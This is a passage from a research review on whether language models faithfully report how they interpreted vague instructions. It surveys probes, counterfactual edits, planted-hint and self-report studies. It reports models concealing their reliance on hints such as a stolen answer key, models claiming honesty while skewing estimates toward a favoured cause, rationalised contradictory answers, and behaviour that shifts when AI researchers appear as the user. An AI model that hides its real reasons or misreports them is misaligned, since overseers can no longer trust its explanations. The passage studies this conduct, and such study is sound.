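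The results differ between models. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which "rabbit" and "habit" were both active before the line began. The model ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that word's features it ended with "habit", so an alternative was still available. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), steering at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found no such effect in smaller models across 8,640 lines. Interventions changed their rhymes only when applied at the rhyming word, so these models appear to settle on a rhyme while writing the line. The size at which planning begins is disputed, since *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 models, the smallest with 1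 billion parameters.

A model may be less likely to choose a reading in advance than to plan a rhyme. The words of a line have to lead up to its rhyme, but an answer about unemployment insurance can start with a definition and go on for a paragraph before it matters which country is meant. A model that plans its rhymes may still settle on the United States only when it has to give a figure.

### Signals that an instruction is ambiguous

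A model can faithfully report choosing between readings only if it represented more than one. Several studies have therefore looked for signs of ambiguity in models' activations. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, trained probes to tell questions such as "Who was the president in 1989?" from clearer versions that name the country. The probes were right 91–97% of the time in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One to three neurons carried much of the signal. Steering three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B made it ask for clarification or decline to answer on about half of the ambiguous questions it had previously answered. Steering one neuron in each of the other models had the same effect on 12–24% of such questions.

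These neurons signal that a question is ambiguous, but not which reading the model will use. They may not even signal ambiguity, because the clear questions often differed from the ambiguous ones only in naming a place or date, and a probe could learn to detect that instead. Zhang and colleagues found that classifiers using only these neurons labelled 89–98% of ordinary trivia questions as clear. This only weakens the objection, because trivia questions also tend to contain names and dates.

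*Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with models' own answers. Four models were right only 36–53% of the time when asked whether sentences like "The man saw the woman with the telescope" were ambiguous, but probes on two of the models reached 90% or more. However, the researchers trained and tested these probes on 142 variants of that one sentence. Replacing "telescope" with "binoculars" keeps it ambiguous, while "book" makes it clear, so the probes may have learned only which nouns are things to look through.

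The closest study to the case of vague instructions is *LLMエージェントにおける指示曖昧性の内部表現解析* (Kaide and Inoue, 2026), a Japanese paper on models that place blocks in a three-dimensional grid. An instruction might say to put the green block on top without saying on top of what, and the model may pick a place anyway. Even when told to output "AMBIGUOUS" in such cases, five models scored only 0.51–0.62 at detecting ambiguity, on a measure where guessing gives about 0.5. Probes on their activations scored 0.58–0.63. Without that instruction, Qwen3-14B's replies were no better than guessing, while the probes scored 0.61–0.66. The signal is weak, and Kaide and Inoue say they did not test whether it affects behaviour. The probes had also learned from thousands of labelled examples that the models did not have, so the gap doesn't show that the models recognised the ambiguity and failed to mention it.

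### Two interpretations at once

A signal of ambiguity could exist even if the model represented only one reading. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) looked for the competing interpretations. In the fragment "After the politician signed the bill", the bill may be what the politician signed, or it may begin a new clause, as in "After the politician signed, the bill was forgotten". The researchers broke the activations of a small model, Pythia-70m, into features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as the subject or object of a verb. More than half of the features they identified for each interpretation were active on such fragments. Turning these features up or down reversed the model's preferred continuation, so they influenced the output.

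Hanna and Mueller then gave a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, complete sentences with questions about them. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", for example, they asked whether the boy had fed the chicken (he had not; someone had fed it to him). The model was right 83% of the time for one type of sentence and 71% for another. If its answers were based on the interpretation it formed while reading, the features behind that interpretation should also have shaped the answers. But the important features for reading and answering overlapped by 0% for one sentence type and 0.2% for the other, and changing the reading features hardly affected the model's accuracy. Many of the features behind the answers simply made "yes" or "no" more likely.

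These questions concerned a sentence the model had read rather than an instruction it had carried out, and the features captured only part of what the models were computing. Even so, the model mostly answered questions about an interpretation correctly while making little use of the internal features that had guided that interpretation. A model's report of how it interpreted an instruction could likewise be accurate without being faithful. Timkey and colleagues cite the finding of parallel interpretations as part of the evidence that language models can maintain several analyses, but say the extent to which they do so is poorly understood. Their own experiments can't settle this for chatbots, because they used a different kind of model in which the researchers set the number of analyses.

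### What a faithful report would be in each case

If the model settled on the American reading before writing, a faithful report identifies what in the prompt led to that reading. "I assumed the United States because you wrote in English" is faithful if the use of English did lead the model to that reading.

If the model settled on a reading while writing, the same sentence may give the right cause but would mislead the user about when the model made the assumption. A faithful report would be closer to "I began with a general explanation and switched to American rules when I had to say how long payments last". The user would then know that the opening paragraphs may apply in Germany too.

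If the reading depended on which words were sampled, the prompt can explain why the American reading had a 70% chance, but not why this answer was American rather than comparative. A faithful report would be something like "I might well have compared several countries, but once I had written 'your state', I continued with the American reading". Calling the American reading the obvious one would be confabulation, because the result was partly luck.

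Models have difficulty giving that kind of report. The text shows which word the model sampled but not how likely that word was, and the model has little access to its last layers, where the probabilities are finalized. Simulating the answer again would give it only an estimate.

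## Finding out what in the prompt led to that reading

Counterfactual edits can test a report such as "I assumed the United States because you wrote in English". They don't require access to the model's activations, so they also work on commercial chatbots.

### Changing one cue

To test a single cue, an experimenter would:

1. run the original prompt many times and label the reading of each answer;
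2. change the cue and leave the rest of the prompt alone;
3. run the edited prompt equally often, with the same settings, and label the answers by the same rules;
4. compare how often each reading appears.

The effect of the edit on a reading $r$ is

$$\Delta_r = p(r \mid \text{edited prompt}) - p(r \mid \text{original prompt}).$$

Suppose 21 of 30 answers to the original prompt are American, but only 15 of 30 answers to the edited one are. The effect of the edit is 50% − 70%, or −20 percentage points. With so few runs, the standard error is about 12 points, so chance could easily produce a difference this large. With 200 runs of each prompt, the standard error falls to about 5 points, and the same difference would be convincing.

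### English, or American terms?

The jurisdiction audit, which put 60 topics to seven models in English and in Chinese, allows a test of "because you wrote in English". When the four US-developed models had to give a single answer, 69.6% of their English answers used American rules, compared with 0.0% of their Chinese answers. If translation is the edit, its effect on the American reading is −69.6 points. Wang and Suresh subtract in the opposite direction, so that a positive number means that language and country go together:

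$$\Delta_{\text{US}} = p(\text{US} \mid \text{English}) - p(\text{US} \mid \text{Chinese}) = 69.6 - 0.0 = 69.6 \text{ points}.$$

This gap was measured on 240 pairs of answers, one for each combination of topic and model. Because answers from the same model tend to be similar, Wang and Suresh estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole models and topics. The 95% interval was 55.8 to 81.7 points. Without a system prompt, the gap was only 28.3 points, because many English answers compared countries or stayed general. This condition is closer to ordinary chatbot use.

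The rival explanation is "because of the terms you used". American vocabulary can't explain most of the gap, because most of the audit's prompts, such as "Food safety inspection and enforcement mechanisms", contain nothing particularly American. It may explain some of it, since "unemployment insurance" is the usual American name and a few prompts use American spellings such as "labor" and "defense". Translating a prompt removes these cues as well as changing the language. It can also add cues, because the Chinese term in the unemployment prompt, 失业保险, is the name of China's own scheme.

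Wang and Suresh acknowledge that the translated wording and the hidden instructions that companies add to their chatbots may both contribute. They therefore describe an association in deployed systems and do not claim to have isolated the effect of language. Hidden instructions are unlikely to explain all of the difference between languages, because Wang and Suresh ran three of the models on their own machines, and one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, used American rules in 49.4% of its English answers and 2.2% of its Chinese ones.

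Separating language from terms takes more versions of the prompt. The percentages below are invented, and show how often the American reading would appear under four different explanations:

| Version of the prompt | Only the language matters | Only the term matters | Both are needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, with "unemployment insurance" | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| English, with "support for people out of work" | 70% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
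| Chinese, with "unemployment insurance" left in English | 0% | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| Chinese throughout | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Translating the whole prompt produces the same 70-point drop under every explanation, so the mixed versions are needed to tell the explanations apart. If both cues are needed, a report that names only the language gives half of the cause. If either cue is enough, changing only the term or only the language has no effect, and an experimenter who tried just those two edits would wrongly conclude that neither cue mattered.

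### Planted hints

Most of the evidence on whether models name the cues that influence them comes from experiments that plant a cue. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin's team added cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before answering) didn't mention it. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

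Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and again with hints that pointed to a wrong option. In one hint, a Stanford professor favoured that option. In another, the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and in another, it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Whenever a model switched to the hinted option, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether that model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

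The judge found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of the 10,276 such switches. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor in 53.9% and the earlier conversation in 35.5%. A user's language or name seems more like the professor hint than the answer key, since nothing about it would prompt a model to mention it, but nobody has tested this.

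These percentages depend heavily on the judging method. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, found acknowledgments in 82.6% of the same cases. It found them in 97.3% of cases with the professor hint, probably because reasoning can mention the professor without admitting that the model followed the advice. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with the Claude judge, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had reported. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and updates to the model may explain the difference.

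The test also ran each version of a question only once. Some models might have switched answers even without the hint, and a random switch away from the right answer would land on the hinted option about a third of the time. Rerunning the questions without a hint would show how many switches to attribute to chance.

The final answer a user sees is less informative than the reasoning. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

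An explanation can leave out a hint without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and any short explanation has to omit something. But some explanations also misdescribe the process. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Analyzing its internal computations showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to get an intermediate value of 0.8. Its written steps, followed literally, would not have led to 4.

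### Cues that newer models still follow

Recent models often ignore planted hints, which makes the older tests less useful. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) instead varies details that might engage a model's own preferences. In one test, the user asks for the most accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentions a bet. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, money goes to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. Another version swaps the causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would send the money to the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro sent it there about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%.

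Gemini and Qwen models often admitted in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good cause. Claude models often wrote that they were ignoring the bet and giving an honest estimate, but they revised the figure until it favored the good cause.

An estimate on the good side might have landed there without the bet, so no single answer can be shown to be biased. Betley and colleagues therefore estimate how many answers the bet affected, assuming that every affected answer lands on the good side:

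$$p_{\text{affected}} = \frac{p_{\text{with bet}} - p_{\text{without bet}}}{1 - p_{\text{without bet}}} = \frac{0.9 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.8.$$

Readings raise the same problem. Suppose a cue increases the share of American answers from 30% to 70%. By the same formula, the cue affected about 57 of every 100 answers, and another 13 were American for other reasons. If the model reports that the cue led to all 70 American answers, about 13 of those reports are wrong, but the experimenter can't tell which. Counterfactual edits can therefore show how often a model should name a cue, but they can seldom show whether it was right to name the cue for a particular answer.

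### Who the user appears to be

Chatbots sometimes receive information that the user didn't type, such as the e-mail address on an account. In a study published by the research organisation Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether such details change answers that have nothing to do with the user. They used 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, people with invented names at the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They put each person's name, e-mail address and background in the context of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and had Claude Sonnet 5 answer the same 100 or so questions for every identity.

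In one task, Claude said what it would do in a dilemma and how confident it was that it would really do it. Its stated confidence was 1.4 points lower for well-known AI people than for ordinary Americans, and it wrote out reasoning before giving that figure 4.0 percentage points more often. Its estimates of how likely it was to solve hard exam questions were also 1.5 points lower for the AI people. The effects were much larger for some individuals. For Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, confidence was 5.0 points lower and Claude wrote out reasoning 25 percentage points more often.

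With 100 questions per person, sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 0.45 points for confidence and 3.5 points for the reasoning rate. A 5-point fall in confidence is therefore far too large to be noise. A 4-point rise in the reasoning rate would mean little for one person, and is convincing only because it is an average over 70 people. The fall in confidence also appeared when the researchers compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Reported confidence was lower for her in 22 models, and the difference was statistically significant in 16.

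The models' written reasoning seldom mentioned the user. Across 14,066 trials with Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6, a judge model found a mention in 118 (0.84%), though it was given only summaries of the reasoning. In the comparison across models, the newest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user in under 3% of cases, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 63%. Most of the fall in Claude's confidence remained when Zhong and colleagues switched reasoning off, so most of the effect did not depend on the model writing about the user.

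These shifts are small and affect confidence rather than readings. An e-mail address ending in ".de" might have a larger effect on which country's rules a chatbot applies, because it is relevant to that choice. The researchers didn't ask the models afterwards whether the user's identity had influenced them, so the models omitted a cause but did not deny it. Anyone testing readings should still keep account details the same in every run.

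### Measuring the effect of a whole concept

A cue can appear in several places at once. A user's expertise, for example, may show in their job title, their vocabulary and the kind of question they ask, so editing only the job title would underestimate the effect of expertise. Matton, Ness and colleagues therefore edited whole concepts in *Walk the Talk?* (2025). A language model listed the concepts in a question, such as the ages or genders of the people in it, and rewrote the question with one concept changed or removed. The model under test usually answered each version 50 times.

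In an introductory example with 100 trials, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the 26-year-old 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 26-year-old, now a man, only 30% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

To cover questions with more than two answers, Matton and colleagues measure how far the whole distribution of answers moves:

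$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|} \sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $Y$ the answer, $c$ the current value of the concept $C$, and $\mathbb{C}'$ the set of alternative values. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is 0 if an edit leaves the distribution unchanged and grows as the two distributions differ more. For the nursing example it is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.74) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.26), or about 0.42. The researchers then count how often the explanations cite each concept as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between these rates and the measured effects.

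On 30 questions designed to invite stereotypes, this correlation was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, it was 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. The uncertainty is too large to rank the models, which are now obsolete. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, at 0.32, but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. All of them mentioned the patient's vital signs, whose effect was 0.07.

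For a vague instruction, the concepts could be the language, the terminology, and any signs of the user's location or expertise. The method would show whether a model's reports cite the concepts that most influenced its reading. But it doesn't measure the direction of a concept's effect, so a report that English steered the model away from American rules would score as well as a correct report that English steered it toward them. Researchers also can't remove the language from a prompt, only replace it with another.

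### When an edit misleads

Even a careful edit may change more than its target. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of gender on hiring decisions by changing pronouns, adding words such as "male", or replacing first names. For Claude Sonnet 4, the versions that revealed an unmentioned bias all favoured women, but the size of the effect varied from 2.8 to 5.1 points. One of the name edits turned "Neil" into "Neila", a much rarer name. Several different edits show a cue's effect better than one, so a test of the effect of language should use more than one translation.

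Detecting a small effect takes a large sample. Across 2,500 applications in the same study, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Thirty runs of a prompt would almost certainly miss an effect that small. When the decision flipped, only 12.4% of responses cited religion.

Some outputs also change after almost any rewording. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automate the search for causes and filter out such cases, for example a story whose heroine changes from Sarah to Anna. A simple control is to reword the prompt while leaving the cue unchanged, and to count only effects larger than those the rewording produces.

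More fundamentally, a cue can change the answer without the model representing any assumption about the user. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) gave models conversations containing cues to the user's country, such as a French shop or the format of a phone number. After one cue, the best model in each family could name the country about 80% of the time when asked. In separate runs, the models answered questions about temperatures, distances and prices, and their use of that country's units rose much more slowly. With no cue, they mostly did not name a country when asked. When they did, it was most often the United States, yet their answers mainly used metric units. A model asked which country it assumed could therefore answer "the United States" even though that assumption had no effect on its original answer.

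The opposite could happen with unemployment insurance. Wang and Suresh suggest that English terms for public institutions may often appear beside American agencies and laws in training data. If so, a prompt in English could make American details more likely even if the model didn't represent the user as living in the United States. Translating the prompt would change the answer in the same way whether or not the model had made that assumption. If it hadn't, the explanation "I assumed you were American because you wrote in English" would identify the right cue but describe an inference the model never made.

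## Asking the model for its report, before or after the answer

Models rarely state unprompted how they interpreted an instruction, so researchers usually have to ask. The report depends on when they ask, whether they use the same conversation or a new one, and how they word the question.

### How often models volunteer an assumption

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked models to write programs that predict risk. In one task, a child-welfare hotline wants to know which children will be reported again within six months. This could mean the risk under past practice, when some families received help after an investigation, or the risk if nobody intervenes. Zhang and Coston treat the second as the intended reading because hotline workers have to decide which reports to investigate, and help given to a family may make a child look safer in the records than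 the child would have been without it. The code shows which reading a response used, since a program that learns from every past case in the same way estimates the risk under past practice.

Without further guidance, five models released by September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, missed the intended reading in 296 of 450 responses across child welfare, healthcare and job training. At least 109 of those 296 responses (37%) told the user that the predictions did not show what would happen without intervention. In many of the others, the user would have had to work this out from the code.

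Zhang and Coston also counted how often models named an assumption behind a method. In one version of the prompts, they told the models to learn only from people who had not received the intervention. This works only under certain conditions, for example if past decisions did not depend on anything that affects the outcome but is missing from the data. Among responses that used a suitable method, six older models named such an assumption in 13 of 534 (2.4%), compared with 95 of 450 (21.1%) for the five newer ones. Among the newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 named one in 29 of 30 child-welfare responses, while the other four together did so in 25 of 120. The rates for reporting how a model read an instruction could be quite different, because these assumptions are about data and the models may have been less likely to justify a method the user had chosen.

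Volunteered statements can also be wrong. When the prompts explained how the predictions would be used, 8.1% of the older models' responses made a misleading claim about what they estimated, nearly always because the code did something other than what the response said. For the newer models, this happened in 2 of 1,350 responses.

A model may fail to mention an assumption because it didn't notice there was a choice. Su and Cardie (2026) tried to separate noticing from mentioning in *Knowing but Not Showing*. They gave ten models, all now old, 1,000 trivia questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?", for example, has different answers in the United States and Britain. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, they typically gave a direct answer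 more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but only on about 5% of ambiguous questions.

Su and Cardie conclude that models can recognize ambiguity but don't show it. The gap between recognizing and showing it is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. Asking "is this ambiguous?" prompts a model to look for a second meaning, and it will often find one that played no part in its answer. When explaining why a question was ambiguous, people often said that it left its scope open, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent or the site of a single battle. Models gave this reason much less often, and instead said that several people or things shared a name. Asking a model in general terms what an instruction left open may therefore fail to reveal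 that the scope was unclear.

A third of the prompts in *Wrong with Confidence* drew a clarification request or refusal, which suggests that newer models may ask more often, but a missing subject is harder to overlook than a missing country. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found less caution in research agents, which search the web and write long reports. When a query left out important details, these agents could return a well-cited answer to a broader or different question, usually without indicating that information was missing.

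### "Could" and "did"

A user who wants to know what shaped an answer might ask "What could have influenced you?" or "What did influence you?". *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), an independent web publication, suggests that the difference matters a great deal. Its author set out to test the timing of the report, and gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 thirty estimation problems, such as the population of Senegal, with an added sentence citing "some sources" for a figure roughly three times or one third of the true value. Such a misleading number is called an anchor, because people's estimates tend to drift towards it.

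The study gave the two models 1,620 prompts in total. Some asked the model to list anything in the prompt that could bias its estimate, either before or after giving the estimate. The study's preregistered prediction was that models would mention the anchor more often when asked before. They nearly always mentioned it in both cases, 100% of the time before and 98% after (one of the paper's tables gives 99.4%). Yet the anchor had moved the typical estimate by 15% or more in only 8 of the 60 combinations of problem and model.

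The models weren't necessarily wrong to say yes. The question was about what was possible, and a misleading figure could bias an estimate whether or not it biased this one, so "yes" is the correct answer. For the same reason, a model asked whether the English language could have influenced its choice of country should say yes even if it would have given the same answer in Chinese.

The next experiment asked the models to list only what had actually changed their estimate, compared with what they would have answered otherwise. The share of lists that blamed the anchor fell to 8.9% before the estimate and 5.0% after it. The lists also became somewhat informative:

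| | Model blamed the anchor | Model did not |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate had moved at least 15% towards the anchor | 10 | 14 |
| Estimate had not | 15 | 321 |

The models reported the anchor's influence in 10 of the 24 cases where their estimate had clearly shifted. They reported it 25 times in all, and the estimate had in fact shifted in only those 10. That is much better than chance but too unreliable for judging a single answer. The result also depends on strict scoring. When a sample was rescored to count any statement that the anchor might have had an influence, the models' reports no longer distinguished the cases where it did.

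The study is small. It covers two models from one company and one type of bias, and only AI models reviewed it. In seven of the eight combinations where the anchor had a clear effect, the typical answer repeated the suggested figure, which is closer to trusting a source than to drifting towards a number. The argument about "could" still holds, because it follows from the meaning of the word.

"Could" questions still have a use. *Could you be wrong* (2025) found that asking a model "Could you be wrong?" after it answers brings out errors, counter-evidence and alternatives missing from the answer. It often also revealed that the model and the user had understood the prompt differently. The user in Leipzig who asks "Could you have misunderstood me?" may well learn that the answer covers the wrong country. But the model is reexamining the prompt and the answer when it replies, and the reply doesn't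 show what it considered the first time.

"What did you assume?" has a different weakness, because it implies the model assumed something. A model that gave a generic answer may name the United States just because the question calls for a country. Adding "if anything" to the question, or offering "no particular country" as a reply, makes it easier for the model to say it made no assumption about the country.

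### Open questions, fixed options and longer lists

An open question lets the model mention a reading that the researchers didn't think of, but someone then has to interpret the reply. Fixed options are easier to score but may suggest an answer the model would not otherwise have given. The format can also determine whether an experiment finds an effect. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026), models described their state in a few words and also rated it on a scale from 1 to 7. After a certain event, the average rating fell by 1.17 points, while the share of positive descriptions rose only from 34.5% to 39.4%, which could be chance. The descriptions were sorted into only three groups, which may have hidden small changes in tone.

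Asking for more detail can also lead a model to mention things that did not affect its answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question, checked whether the model's answer changed, and looked for the inserted word in its explanation. They tested 62 models and asked half of them for explanations ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". Longer explanations mentioned more of the words that had changed the answer, but also more of those that had not. Larger models did better on both counts, so their trade-off was better at any length.

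Asking a model for every assumption behind an answer about unemployment insurance would probably have the same effect. The model might mention how it interpreted "coverage", which a short report would skip, but also list several assumptions that made no difference to the answer. Researchers should therefore keep the requested length fixed when comparing models, and count false mentions as well as omissions.

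### The same conversation or a new one

A report can draw on activations left over from writing the answer only if the model is asked in the same conversation, but there the model can also reread the answer. In a new conversation containing only the original prompt, the model can do neither, so it has to predict how it usually interprets the instruction. That prediction may be wrong for a particular answer, such as one that happened to compare several countries.

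Researchers can also paste the answer into a new conversation and ask the model which country the answer assumes. The model then has the same text as before but isn't told who wrote it.

A model may be more critical of its work in a new conversation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition problem that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved by testing one example and then claiming to have examined all the others. The original solution didn't mention this shortcut. When shown that step in a separate chat, the model said the deduction was obviously invalid. This judgement was right, but the model reached it by checking the text, so it can't show whether the model was aware of the problem while writing.

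The labels "before" and "after" can be misleading. *The Self-Report Inversion* put both requests in a single message, so the request for a list of influences was already in the model's context when it wrote its estimate, even if the list came second. This seems to have changed the estimates. The anchor had a clear effect in 13.3% of the combinations of problem and model with no request for a list, 8.3% when the list came first, and 6.7% when it came second. These differences amount to only a few combinations. To study answers as users normally get them, researchers have to ask for the report in a later message.

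### Reports while the model is working

In long tasks, researchers can also collect a report at every step. Szeider did this with four leading models as of October 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4). The models had to submit data to a program that rejected every submission for a new reason, so they could never succeed. With each action, they also had to describe their current state and rate how unpleasant it was.

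The models could also use a tool described as clearing "processing strain" and restoring a neutral state. The tool only returned a message saying that the reset was complete. If the ratings tracked progress on the task, using the tool should not have affected them, but they fell in all four models, by 0.38 points for GPT-5.1 and by 1.38 to 1.52 for the others. A neutral tool for checking the system status had a smaller effect in every model.

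Further runs showed that the tool's description accounted for most of the change. With the soothing description and a neutral reply, the ratings fell by 1.29 points. Two of the models still showed the effect when Szeider told them to ignore such language and report only on their progress.

Reporting immediately therefore didn't protect the models from suggestion. This doesn't prove that the reports were false, because reading about a reset changes a model's activations, and Szeider accepts that the ratings might have tracked a state that words can alter. Strain is also much vaguer to report than a country. But researchers could easily adapt the design by adding a line such as "regional settings loaded" after the model's answer, and then asking which country the answer used. The report should be the same with or without that line, because the answer was already finished when the line was added.

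### Stating the reading first

If a model reports its interpretation before it answers, for example by writing "I'll assume you are in the United States", the report becomes part of the text from which it generates the answer. The report can then help cause the answer, which a report written afterwards cannot do. Siegel and colleagues call the two orders explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain, and found that models tended to be more confident in their answers when they explained first.

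A model can state its interpretation before answering without that statement affecting the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested whether reasoning affects the answer by cutting it off after each sentence and asking for the answer immediately. If the answer stays the same however early the cut, the later reasoning probably didn't determine it. This test works poorly when the stated interpretation is the model's default, because a model that usually assumes the United States will usually give American rules even without the sentence stating that assumption. A better test is to replace "the United States" with "Germany" in that sentence and see whether the rest of the answer switches to German rules.

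Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, applied this kind of replacement to reasoning. Their benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The test then has three steps:

1. The model solves the problem normally, and a judge records which answer its reasoning supports and which it finally gives.
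2. The researchers place the flawed argument at the start of the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue.
3. The judge checks whether the new reasoning and answer fit together, and whether anything changed.

If $o$ is the original output and $o'$ the output after the insertion, the model passes when

$$\chi(o) = 1, \quad \chi(o') = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \kappa(o, o') = 1.$$

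Here $\chi$ is 1 if an output supports the same answer throughout or explains why it switched to another, and $\kappa$ is 1 if the insertion changed either the answer that the model's own reasoning supports or its final answer. Han and colleagues exclude cases where the model's original reasoning already supported the wrong answer, because the insertion could not reveal anything in those cases.

Twelve open-weight reasoning models failed in 49.7% of cases. Qwen3-32B passed 73% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 28%. Most failures involved incoherence after the insertion, often because a model dropped the flawed argument and gave a different answer without saying why, which Han and colleagues call a silent correction.

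The failure rate of about half can't be read as the share of ordinary reasoning that has no effect on the answer, because the inserted arguments were wrong and a capable model has good reason to abandon them. A model that openly points out the flaw and returns to its original answer still fails under the formula, because nothing has changed. Pass rates were lowest where errors are easiest to demonstrate, at 24% for code and 28% for mathematics, and highest for legal decisions, at 70%. An altered interpretation such as "I'll assume you are in Germany" contains no error to correct, so models may follow it more often than they followed these arguments, though *RFEval* did not test this.

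Han and colleagues could not run the standard test on commercial models because it requires editing the model's reasoning, which providers often prevent. When they put the argument in an earlier message instead, models often attributed it to the user. An interpretation stated in the visible answer is easier to edit, because developers usually send the whole conversation with each request and can change the model's earlier answers.

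### When the answer comes first in all but order

A model can also state a reading to justify an answer it was already inclined to give. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for this using ordinary questions, without the planted hints of earlier experiments. They asked 15 chat and reasoning models, plus one model without chat training, pairs of questions such as whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, and whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the salt flat in Argentina, so the correct answers are no and yes.

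Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. It also answered no to the second in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, the stated reason was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The model had changed its reading of "south of" between the two questions, and both readings supported a no. Someone who saw only the second conversation would see a stated interpretation followed by a matching answer, and would have no reason to be suspicious.

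A pair of questions counted as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or no, and its answers to the question it got wrong more often erred in that direction. Of 4,834 pairs, 13.5% were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These are older models, and the rates for newer ones may differ.

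Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the model might instead recall different facts when the order of a question changes, and then reason honestly from them. But in the typical model, the argument changed while the facts stayed the same in 18% of unfaithful pairs, which differences in recall can't explain. Probes also found signs of the preferred answer before the reasoning began.

This test would be hard to use on vague instructions. Answering no to both questions is a contradiction only if the words mean the same thing each time. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore spent five rounds removing ambiguous questions, which lowered the rates from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%. Some of the apparent rationalisation had come from questions with more than one reasonable reading. Vague instructions normally have several reasonable readings, so a model that uses American rules one day and compares countries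 the next hasn't contradicted itself.

### A written record of assumptions

*Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) describes a system for long calculations in theoretical physics, in which several language models work together and keep a shared record called a ledger. Before the main model derives anything, it must write down how it understands the problem, which definitions and conventions it will use, and where the results should apply. If the problem has more than one reasonable reading, it must record its choice as an assumption.

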